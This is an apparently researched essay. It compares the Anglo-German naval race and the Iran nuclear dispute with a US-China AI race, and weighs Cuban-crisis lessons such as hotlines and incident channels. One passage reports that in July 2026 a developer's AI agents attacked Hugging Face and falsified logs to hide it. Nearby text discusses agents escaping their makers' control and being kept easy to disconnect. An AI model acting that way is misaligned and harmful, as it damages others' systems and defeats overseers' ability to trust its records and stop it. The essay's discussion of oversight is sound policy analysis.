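British ministers began to suspect that Germany was building faster than its published programme. Germany had placed some orders early, and the arms maker Krupp had enlarged its capacity for guns and gun mountings, the parts of a battleship that took longest to make. H. H. Mulliner, who ran a British arms firm that stood to gain from new orders, had been passing on warnings about Krupp since 1906. In March 1909 ministers told Parliament that Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912. The Admiralty asked for six new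 ships, David Lloyd George and Winston Churchill wanted four, and the opposition's slogan was "We want eight, and we won't wait". The government eventually ordered eight. By the end of March 1912 Germany had nine dreadnoughts, counting battlecruisers.

The error came from estimating what the rival could build, as it did in the later missile gap. Ships on a slipway were easy to count, but a stock of gun mountings might mean the rival was secretly speeding up construction or just planning carefully.

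The cost strained both governments. According to A. J. P. Taylor, British naval spending rose from about £29 million in 1900 to £40 million in 1910, and German spending from £7 million to £21 million. In 1909 a fight over new taxes brought down the German chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow. In Britain, Lloyd George's budget, which taxed the rich to pay for battleships and pensions, set off a constitutional crisis.

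In February 1912 the British war secretary, Lord Haldane, went to Berlin to seek a settlement. The German government wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a European war in return for slower German warship building. Britain would promise only to take no part in an unprovoked attack on Germany, because it feared a broader pledge would leave France exposed. Tirpitz and the Kaiser also refused to give up a further amendment to the navy law, which added three battleships. The talks failed. Fearon's commitment problem was part of the difficulty, since each side would have had to trust the other to keep its word in a future war.

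The race slackened anyway. In March 1912 Churchill, by then the minister in charge of the navy, announced that Britain would keep 60 per cent more dreadnoughts than Germany and lay down two ships for every one that Germany added to its programme. He also proposed a "naval holiday", a year in which neither country would start a new ship, but Germany didn't accept. In February 1913 Tirpitz told a Reichstag committee that he could accept a ratio of 16 to 10. Germany was shifting money to its army, where spending rose from £41 million in 1910 to £88 million in 1914. When news of Archduke Franz Ferdinand's murder reached Kiel on 28 June 1914, British battleships were in the harbour on a friendly visit.

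The ratio of 16 to 10 gave the two navies a stopping point without a treaty. It was simple, and each side could check it by counting ships. But they reached it only after fourteen years, when Germany could no longer hope to win and had more urgent worries on land. Conditions for restraint were otherwise good. A battleship has no civilian use, so nobody could mistake it for commercial investment. It took two or three years to build, which left the other side time to respond. Germany also published its plans years ahead in its navy laws, although this made it embarrassing for the Kaiser and Tirpitz to abandon them. Cabinets and parliaments made the decisions on both sides, and either government could slow the race by ordering fewer ships.

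### The naval race and the war of 1914

Sir Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary in 1914, said the arms race had made war "inevitable". According to History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars*, the peacemakers of 1919 agreed and made disarmament an aim of the League of Nations. Events in the 1930s seemed to prove him wrong, because the democracies' failure to keep up with Germany, Italy and Japan looked like the cause of the next war.

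Historians still disagree about how much the battleships mattered. Paul Kennedy counts the German fleet among the main causes of hostility between Britain and Germany. Christopher Clark thinks that Britain moved closer to France and Russia mainly to protect its empire, and that the naval race, which Britain was winning, was no serious threat. David Stevenson puts more weight on the build-up of armies from 1912. All three could be partly right, because the fleet may have helped determine which side Britain took without doing much to start the war.

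The race between the armies fits the preventive theory better. Russia was expanding its army under a programme due to finish in 1917, and German generals feared they couldn't win a war after that. At a meeting with the Kaiser in December 1912, Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, wanted war "the sooner the better". Tirpitz asked for an eighteen-month delay because the navy wasn't ready.

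Fearon explains why no bargain removed this fear. Russia could have promised not to press Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally, too hard in the Balkans, but a stronger Russia would have had strong reason to break that promise. He thinks the preventive motive made German leaders more willing to risk war but didn't cause the war by itself, because they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would let Austria punish Serbia.

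The outbreak of war in 1914 gives some support to the view that slow races lead to sudden crises. Years of arming preceded the July crisis, and the great powers were at war within six weeks of the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand. But the naval race, which had alarmed the public most, had already eased, and the crisis began with a quarrel over Serbia. In Ferguson's forecast of a crisis over Taiwan, a race likewise raises the stakes of an existing dispute.

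### Iran and the thirteen months

In April 2006 Iran announced that it had begun enriching uranium. Graham Allison, the Harvard political scientist, called the confrontation "a slow motion Cuban Missile Crisis" in the Miami Herald's *Acquiescense, Attack, and a Nuclear Iran*. He expected it to unfold over the next thirteen months and end with President George W. Bush having to choose between accepting a nuclear Iran and attacking the country.

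Ignatius (2006), in *An Iranian Missile Crisis*, worried that the better analogy might be 1914. He noted that most estimates put an Iranian bomb five to ten years away. Zbigniew Brzezinski, a former national security adviser, told him, "Time is on our side," and urged Bush to slow down. The thirteen months passed without a showdown. Allison's *Will Iran be Obama's Cuban Missile Crisis* (The Washington Post, March 2012) described the same choice in much the same words, with Barack Obama in Bush's place.

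Uranium enrichment has no natural end point. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs, and centrifuges remove the others. The table shows how many of the other 993 have been removed at each enrichment level, ignoring the uranium-235 lost in the process.

| Enrichment level | Main use | Other atoms removed | When Iran reached it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
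| About 4% | Fuel for power stations | 825 | 2006 |
| 20% | Fuel for research reactors | 965 | 2010 |
| 60% | A few special reactors, or a crude bomb | 988 | 2021 |
| 90% | Nuclear weapons | 992 | Not known to have been reached; inspectors found traces at 84% in 2023 |

Most of the work of enriching uranium to bomb grade is done by the time it is ready for a power station. Litwak (2014) points out in *Iran's Nuclear Chess* that centrifuges that make reactor fuel can keep running and make bomb material. Higher enrichment levels are easier to interpret because ordinary power stations have no use for uranium enriched to 60 per cent.

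Iran's opponents had several ways to respond short of war. Stuxnet damaged centrifuges, gunmen and bombers killed Iranian scientists, and sanctions cut Iran's oil income. Each of these measures helped postpone the choice that Allison expected.

Governments also drew different red lines. Obama's was Iran building a weapon. Litwak thinks this delayed any decision to use force, and that Iran's deliberate ambiguity would make it hard to tell when it had crossed the line. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, chose a more measurable limit. At the United Nations in September 2012, he drew a line across a cartoon bomb to show how much uranium enriched to 20 per cent he would tolerate. The limit was roughly 240 kilograms, enough for one weapon after further enrichment. Iran stayed below it by converting some of its stock into material for reactor fuel, but kept installing centrifuges, which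 the limit didn't cover.

### Breakout time and the 2015 agreement

In Iran's case, breakout time usually means the time needed to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Litwak reports that American discussions often mentioned a minimum of 12 to 18 months, to give the United States time to organise a response. A government could therefore limit the danger without determining what Iran intended.

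The agreement of July 2015 set numerical limits to meet this goal. For fifteen years, Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and keep a stock of no more than 300 kilograms. For ten years, it could enrich with no more than 5,060 centrifuges, all of its oldest type. Making material for one bomb from natural uranium takes roughly 5,000 units of separative work, the standard measure of enrichment effort. Each centrifuge did about 0.9 units a year, so all of them together did about 4,550 and would have needed around 13 months. Using the permitted stock would have shortened that somewhat. American officials estimated the breakout time at a year or more, up from two or three months before the talks.

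The terms resembled Allison's 2012 proposal for a 5 per cent enrichment limit, strict inspections and recognition of Iran's right to enrich for power stations. He was much better at describing a possible settlement than at predicting when leaders would need it.

For a few years, the agreement gave the rivalry a stopping point that both sides could check, because inspectors measured the uranium and watched the centrifuges. A small number of leaders could also hold their countries to it. Litwak calls Ayatollah Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, the "final arbiter" of any agreement. But an American president couldn't bind his successor. In May 2018 Donald Trump withdrew from the agreement and restored sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. Fearon's theory concerns promises by a rising state, but here the stronger state broke the bargain.

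Iran stayed within the limits for about a year and then used salami tactics, exceeding them in announced steps. It exceeded the permitted stock in 2019, resumed enrichment to 20 per cent in January 2021 and reached 60 per cent that April, days after an explosion damaged its plant at Natanz. Each step brought protests or more sanctions, but none led to an open attack on the nuclear sites. Sabotage also had a limit here, since Iran responded to the damage at Natanz by enriching further.

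### Why the attack came in 2025

By October 2023 Iran was able to make enough weapons-grade uranium for a first bomb within weeks, according to *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability*, a study of Iran's strategy between 2023 and 2025. Iranian leaders at first treated this ability as an asset. The head of Iran's atomic agency said in January 2024 that the country already had the deterrence it needed. This confidence had some basis, because Washington twice held back from formally censuring Iran for fear that it would expand its nuclear programme.

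In April 2024, after Israel bombed the Iranian consulate in Syria, Iran launched more than 300 missiles and drones at Israel. Iranian officials also began to threaten openly to build nuclear weapons if Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites. According to one theory, such threats should work if a state can make bomb material, has a great deal at stake and keeps a programme that isn't plainly military. Iran arguably met all three conditions.

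Iran's other defences then collapsed. In September Israel killed the leaders of Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally, and destroyed about two-thirds of the group's rockets and missiles. In October it destroyed Iran's best air defences and much of the equipment for making missile fuel. Iranian officials made fewer nuclear threats as the danger rose, presumably because they feared inviting an attack. Iranian scientists had secretly begun research that would shorten the time needed to build a nuclear weapon.

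On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites, scientists and military leaders, and the United States joined nine days later. Trump had given Iran sixty days to reach a new agreement, and he said Israel had attacked on the sixty-first. The fighting stopped on 24 June. The slow rivalry did eventually lead to a deadline and a confrontation measured in days, but this happened more than nineteen years after Allison's first article.

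Powell's model helps explain the timing. Iran had for some time been only weeks away from having enough material for a bomb, so the shift in power that Israel feared wasn't new. But Israel could now expect to suffer less in a war, because Hezbollah and Iran's missiles could no longer do as much damage in return. Iran's secret research was also a key factor in Israel's decision to attack, according to *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability*, although American intelligence agencies didn't conclude from it that Iran had decided to build a bomb. Inspectors could weigh uranium, but computer modelling and work on explosives were much harder to see and interpret. Debs and Monteiro describe a similar situation.

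The strikes of June 2025 set Iran's nuclear programme back but did not remove its most dangerous product, uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which lay in tunnels too deep for American bombs. A broader campaign against Iran began in 2026. A preventive attack that only delays a rival may have to be repeated, and it gives the rival more reason to want the weapon.

### Where the two cases differ from AI

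The most important difference is that Iran had no nuclear weapons, so Israel and the United States could bomb it without risking their own destruction. An American attack on Chinese data centres, or a Chinese attack on American ones, would carry that risk. Iran's experience is therefore poor evidence that either country would attack the other to stop its AI programme. It is better evidence that being close to a dangerous capability can invite an attack instead of deterring one, at least when the attacker expects to suffer little in return.

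Britain and Germany were more evenly matched, and neither attacked the other's fleet to stop it growing. But their race was unusually easy to follow. If new AI models or methods can change the balance within months, governments will have less time to settle on something like the ratio of 16 to 10. They also have no unit as simple as the battleship for expressing such a ratio.

Governments led both races, rather than private firms competing for customers. Krupp and Mulliner's firm lobbied for naval orders, but they built warships and guns for governments and couldn't have sustained a naval race on private sales. The Iranian state ran its own centrifuges. A government could stop simply by cancelling an order or switching off its machines. American AI companies have their own investors and hundreds of millions of users, so they could keep building even if the government lost interest in the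 race.

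## Which lessons of crisis history still apply

Officials have drawn advice from the Cuban missile crisis ever since it ended. Each piece relied on some feature of October 1962, such as Khrushchev's ability to yield by ordering ships and missiles home. An AI race lasting years may lack that feature even where it is present in a sudden AI incident, meaning an accident or attack that unfolds in hours or days, such as one country's AI agents breaking into a rival's power grid.

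### The settlement of 1962 and the measures of 1963

On the last Saturday of the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy's advisers gave him a choice between attacking and accepting the Soviet missiles. Graham Allison writes in The New York Times that Kennedy instead combined a public pledge not to invade Cuba if the Soviets withdrew their missiles, a private threat to attack within 24 hours if Khrushchev refused, and a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey within six months.

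The missiles in Turkey were fifteen Jupiters, which could reach the western Soviet Union. On 29 October the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, brought Robert Kennedy a letter that put the trade in writing, but Robert Kennedy handed it back the next day. The last Jupiters left Turkey in April 1963. The no-invasion pledge also stayed informal, because the president had made it conditional on UN inspections, which Castro refused.

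On 20 June 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up the hotline, a direct link for written messages between Washington and Moscow. On 5 August, they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty dates from 1968, after Kennedy had died and Khrushchev had lost power, although the Belfer Center's *Lessons from the Cuban Missile Crisis for Today's Crises*, an account of a 2012 panel, also credits them with that treaty.

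| Lesson | Basis in 1962 and 1963 | Condition it relied on | Does it hold in a slow race? | Does it hold in a sudden AI incident? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the rival a way out | No-invasion pledge; Jupiter trade | One concession could end the dispute | Partly; no single concession ends the race | Yes, if the rival accepts that it was an accident |
| Buy time before acting | A week of secret debate; the quarantine | Delay was worth more than the danger it added | Only if somebody uses the time | Only if engineers have prepared for it |
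| Keep a direct channel | Slow letters in 1962; the hotline | Each side knew what its own forces were doing | For misunderstandings, but not for the pace | Yes, with staff and an agreed threshold |
| Commit visibly | Kennedy's television address | The rival could yield by one recognisable act | No | Only for a few vital targets |
| Raise risk in steps | Quarantine, nuclear alert, invasion plans | Both felt the danger and either could end it | No | No |
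| Turn a near miss into rules | Hotline; test ban | Both drew the same lesson and could check compliance | Only for rules that rivals can check | Yes |

### Leaving the rival a way out

Nicholas Burns, a former American diplomat on the Belfer Center's panel, thought the main lesson of the crisis was that a government has to leave its adversary a way out short of complete surrender. Kennedy had said much the same at American University in June 1963, when he warned against making an enemy choose between humiliating retreat and war.

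The thirteen-day model of Dixit and colleagues can be used to calculate how a face-saving offer affects a leader's decision to concede. Suppose that on the last day winning is worth 1, the rival has an even chance of conceding, and humiliation raises the loss from backing down to 3. A leader should then concede only if the loss from a catastrophe would exceed 4. A face-saving offer that cuts the loss from backing down to 1 lowers that threshold to 2, so a leader who puts the loss from a catastrophe at 3 would concede only with the offer.

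Khrushchev could tell the public that he had saved Cuba from invasion, but not that Kennedy had agreed to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Kennedy's former advisers didn't confirm the trade until the 1980s, so for two decades Americans learned a version in which toughness alone had worked. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in October 1964, and Cuba was among their complaints. Soon after the crisis, Vasily Kuznetsov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, told the American negotiator John McCloy that the United States would never be able to do this to his country again. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States. Cuba probably wasn't the only reason, since some of that build-up had started before the crisis.

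A humiliated rival in a slow race stays in the competition and has a new reason to speed up. Giving rivals a way to back down without humiliation therefore matters at least as much as in a crisis. It is harder to arrange, because no single concession ends the race, and thousands of employees and investors would notice a slowdown that two leaders had secretly agreed to.

Either side can cite safety as a reason to slow down without losing face. A developer that delays a model to repair its safeguards, as several did in 2026, doesn't appear to be yielding to anyone. Diplomats can also save face by using different names for the same talks. When the two governments agreed to hold AI talks in September 2026, the White House called them the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation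 On AI* (2026).

If a country's AI agents cause damage in a sudden incident, its government can call it an accident, have the agents shut down and offer help, but the other government has to be willing to believe that it was an accident.

### Buying time

If Kennedy had been forced to choose on the first day, he would probably have bombed the missile sites, because his advisers were then discussing only military action. The quarantine gave him more days and kept out further weapons, but Soviet crews went on preparing the missiles already in Cuba. Waiting made sense because Kennedy used the time to find a better option, and a better option was worth some extra danger.

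Waiting does little harm on any one day of a slow race, but it helps only if somebody uses the time, for example to train inspectors or improve safeguards. If both sides only build more capable models, they reach the dangerous stage no better prepared.

A sudden AI incident may be over before any leader hears of it. In the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy had six days between seeing the photographs and speaking on television. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and tried to hide the attack by falsifying logs, as VOA recounts from Reuters. The attack ended on 13 July, but by OpenAI's own account, the company didn't establish that its agents were probably responsible until a week later, on 20 July.

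Engineers therefore have to create that time in advance, by making agents easy to disconnect and keeping logs that agents can't alter. A rule that a person must approve any military response would also help, since people take longer than machines and can wait for an explanation. But armed forces have a motive to avoid that delay. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says China's military wants to use AI to act faster than its adversaries. He warns that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

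### Public commitments and rising risk

Kennedy committed himself on 22 October by demanding on television that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba. He also told the Kremlin that he would hold it responsible for any attack on the United States from Cuba, however it started, so Khrushchev could no longer hope to escape the consequences by blaming the Cubans or a disobedient officer.

A public commitment puts pressure on a rival who can satisfy it with one recognisable act, but the AI race offers no such act. In Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump declared that the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. This visibly committed him to keep going, but Xi could do nothing to yield to it, and it may mainly make it harder for Trump to accept a limit later. Commitments also weaken over the years, because Trump can't bind the next president and investors can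 stop paying for data centres whatever he has promised.

Holding a state responsible for attacks from its territory might be more useful in an AI incident than in the Cuban missile crisis, because it would give each government a reason to control its companies' AI agents. But a government that had promised to retaliate could be obliged to do so after an accident. It would have been clear where a missile launched from Cuba came from, whereas investigators might need weeks to trace an intrusion. A government would be wise to limit such promises to attacks on a few targets whose loss could start a war, such as nuclear command systems.

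Kennedy also raised the risk in steps. On 24 October the US Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers and long-range missiles, went to an alert one level short of war. Low-level flights over Cuba and open preparations for an invasion added to the pressure. Both leaders could see the danger growing, and Kennedy could reverse most of the steps as soon as Khrushchev gave way.

Pushing ahead with AI raises a shared risk too, but it is weak evidence of resolve because it often benefits the government doing it. In the safer version of the monthly race, pushing was the better choice whatever the rival did, so a cautious government would behave like a reckless one. The danger is also hard to withdraw, because a developer can't recall a model that strangers have already downloaded, whereas a navy can quickly lift a blockade. In a sudden incident, neither government may know how much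 of the danger it controls, so adding to it would be reckless.

The United States and China have each tried to pressure the other in steps by restricting supplies that AI and other industries need. Washington restricted chips and chipmaking machines, and Beijing restricted rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. Paul Triolo calls this strategy of escalating in order to de-escalate "a dead end" in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a specialist forum published after the two presidents met in May 2026. He thinks it harmed companies and allies without giving either side stable leverage. The pressure had some effect, since Washington had eased some chip controls and Beijing had suspended some of its own restrictions, but neither government slowed AI development as a result. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met again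 in Shenzhen, Washington restricted remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

### Whether a reputation for resolve carries over

Advice to stand firm often rests on the belief that a government that yields once will face more demands. In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling called a country's reputation for action one of the few things worth fighting over. Kennedy had the same worry. After his meeting with Khrushchev in Vienna went badly in June 1961, he told the journalist James Reston that Khrushchev probably took the Bay of Pigs as a sign that Kennedy had no guts.

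The political scientist Jonathan Mercer argued in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), a study of crises before the First World War, that a state seldom gets a reputation for weakness among its adversaries. In his account, people explain behaviour they dislike by character and behaviour they like by circumstances. They therefore see a rival that stands firm as resolute, but assume that one that backs down had no choice this time.

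Daryl Press reached a similar conclusion in a different way in *Calculating Credibility* (2005). Khrushchev repeatedly set deadlines for the Western powers to leave Berlin and let each one pass, but Press found that American and British officials took his threats more seriously as Soviet power grew. They judged him by what he could do and what he had at stake.

Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo argued in 2015 that researchers who study only crises will miss much of the effect of reputation, because a state known for firmness may never be challenged and so never appear among the cases. They found that states which had backed down in the past were more likely to face new challenges. Danielle Lupton argues in *Reputation for Resolve* (2020) that individual leaders acquire their own reputations early in office. In a race that outlasts several presidents, each new president would have to build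 that reputation again.

Whether reputation carries over matters more when there are many small tests. In the monthly race, a government lost 1 each time it sabotaged its rival, as much as it lost by letting the rival push for eight months. If reputation carries over fully, one act of sabotage could prevent five years of those losses, worth 7.5. If it doesn't carry over at all, the government would have to sabotage its rival every month, losing 60 over five years to avoid losing 7.5.

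None of this research concerned AI. Reputations for resolve should be weaker in the AI race, because rivals seldom agree that one of them has yielded, and a move that looks firm may have been made only for commercial reasons. A reputation for keeping agreements would be easier to earn, because the parties have written down what each must do.

### From the hotline to the AI incident channel

Khrushchev's conciliatory letter of 26 October 1962 took about half a day to reach Kennedy in full, because the American embassy in Moscow had to translate it and send it in sections. The hotline, which opened on 30 August 1963, cut the delay to minutes. It used teleprinters rather than telephones, so each leader had a written text and a little time to think.

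The hotline between Washington and Moscow was first used in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, the US Navy sent aircraft towards the scene. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were going to investigate, not to join the war. The message was useful because Johnson knew what his aircraft were doing and Kosygin had people on duty to receive it.

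American and Chinese officials have been trying to arrange something similar for AI since Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. The first formal talks, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American fears of runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the paper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

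Biden and Xi's statement on nuclear weapons followed in Peru that November. It covered only the decision to use the weapons, although the Los Angeles Times describes it as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. A general could still rely on AI to judge whether enemy missiles were coming, as long as a person gave the order to fire.

Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but it showed little interest until Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments. Before Trump went to Beijing in May 2026, officials discussed an emergency channel. Specialists in DigiChina's forum list new trade and investment boards among the summit's results but mention no AI agreement. Fudan University (2026) was more positive, crediting the presidents with putting AI into a more practical framework for talks.

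On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. According to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), the proposal left out chip export controls, the subject that had derailed the Geneva talks. Days later in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to set up an incident channel and a regular dialogue, and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

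Each side still suspected the other's motives. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, doubts China's claims that it isn't interested in human-level AI. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators had said Washington sought the September talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand.

The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November added little that outsiders can check. VOA reports that the presidents' understanding on human involvement in military decisions is not in any written statement from the talks. Bessent described it as covering "major" operations, but neither "major" nor "involved" is defined, so an officer who had seconds to approve a machine's plan would count as involved. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that China's official account contains no specific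 safety mechanism.

### What an incident channel can do

A channel would mainly help a government tell an accident from an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher cited in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says that if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure in either country, it is unclear how the other government could show that it hadn't ordered the intrusion. That government could start by promptly sending a warning with technical details that the victim could compare with its own logs.

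Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. After an accident, both governments usually want the truth to come out quickly. But an attacker could use a communication channel between the governments to pass off an attack as an accident, so the credibility of a message depends on the evidence sent with it.

The 1967 message also depended on the sender knowing what had happened. In the Hugging Face case, an official in Washington would have had nothing to report for a week. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that by 17 November 2026 neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or what should follow an alert. Triolo says the channel will last only if it protects sensitive information. A full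 report on how an agent broke into a network could teach the other country how to do it.

Governments often cut communication channels when relations are at their worst. According to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*, the American and Chinese militaries have held talks on safety at sea under an agreement signed in 1998. China suspended them in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives, Nancy Pelosi, visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024. In February 2023, when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A crisis over Taiwan is one of the most likely settings for a dangerous AI incident, and Beijing might not answer a call from Washington during such a crisis.

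No part of the arrangement limits how fast either country develops AI. After Shenzhen, Bessent said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that the understanding has nothing to do with competition and that American laboratories need to keep their lead. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship can support, because China is near enough to believe it can catch up. A channel might indirectly slow development if successful exchanges build the trust for later limits, or speed it up if the two governments feel safer and race with less worry.

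### Turning a near miss into rules

The test ban treaty was less sudden than it looks. Negotiators had been discussing a ban since 1958 and were stuck on underground tests, which are hard to tell from earthquakes. By early 1963 the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviet Union offered three at most. In July, negotiators in Moscow left underground tests out of the treaty and finished in under two weeks. Each side could detect the banned tests without entering the other's territory.

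The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but it didn't stop the arms race. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it, nearly all of them underground. Rules on AI incidents and human control could similarly remove some of the worst side effects of the AI race while each country keeps improving its models.

Kennedy and Khrushchev also both feared a war that neither could control. American and Chinese officials don't seem to have drawn the same lesson from Mythos. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, writing in DigiChina's forum, says Beijing first suspected American hype or an excuse to deny China access, then came to worry that American companies would build powerful hacking tools, keep them from China and leave Chinese networks exposed. Slower development would not remove that fear. Triolo suggests that Washington consider letting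 China share in the defensive uses of such models, which would address the fear more directly.

Accidents such as the one at Hugging Face are more promising. An agent that escapes its maker's control threatens both countries in the same way, and neither loses much by reporting it. The two governments agreed to set up their channel about two months after that attack, but they had already been discussing one before May, so the timing doesn't prove a link.

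### Whether slowness is an advantage

A long race gives governments more time than Kennedy had. He could not negotiate an inspection system before he made his offer. Over several years, two governments could count chips, test monitoring equipment and agree on definitions for the graded response levels that Liu Chong wants. They could start by notifying each other of accidents, then share testing methods, and discuss limits on training only once those steps had worked. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, recommends starting with easy subjects, such as farm trade, to build trust.

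Early mistakes are also easier to correct in a slow race. If a threshold for reporting incidents proves too low, officials can raise it the next year. Kennedy and Khrushchev couldn't have tried out a settlement on 27 October and revised it later.

Leaders without a deadline put off politically painful choices. Suppose, for illustration, that accepting limits on AI would immediately lose a president 2 units of political support and prevent harm equal to 0.5 units a year. Over ten years the limits would prevent 5 units of harm, far more than the support lost. But a president with three years left who counts only the harm prevented in that time would weigh a gain of 1.5 against a loss of 2, and wait. A successor with a full four-year term would break even, and a year later would also prefer to wait. Kennedy couldn't pass the missiles on to a successor, because he expected the harm within days.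 The calculation fits Xi less well, since he has no term limit, though he too can let a problem grow.

Recent diplomacy gives the reply some support. Washington and Beijing took nearly three years after the Woodside meeting to agree to set up an incident channel. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, but they set no date, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Liao expects deadly AI mistakes to recur until a catastrophe forces everyone to reconsider. He wants governments to work out in advance how an AI error could start or prolong a war.

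Governments can set deadlines for themselves without waiting for a catastrophe. Trump and Xi planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026, and could use that meeting to set a deadline for naming the channel's staff and agreeing on its reporting threshold. Missing the deadline would embarrass them, but it wouldn't lead to an attack, unlike missing the one Trump gave Iran in 2025.
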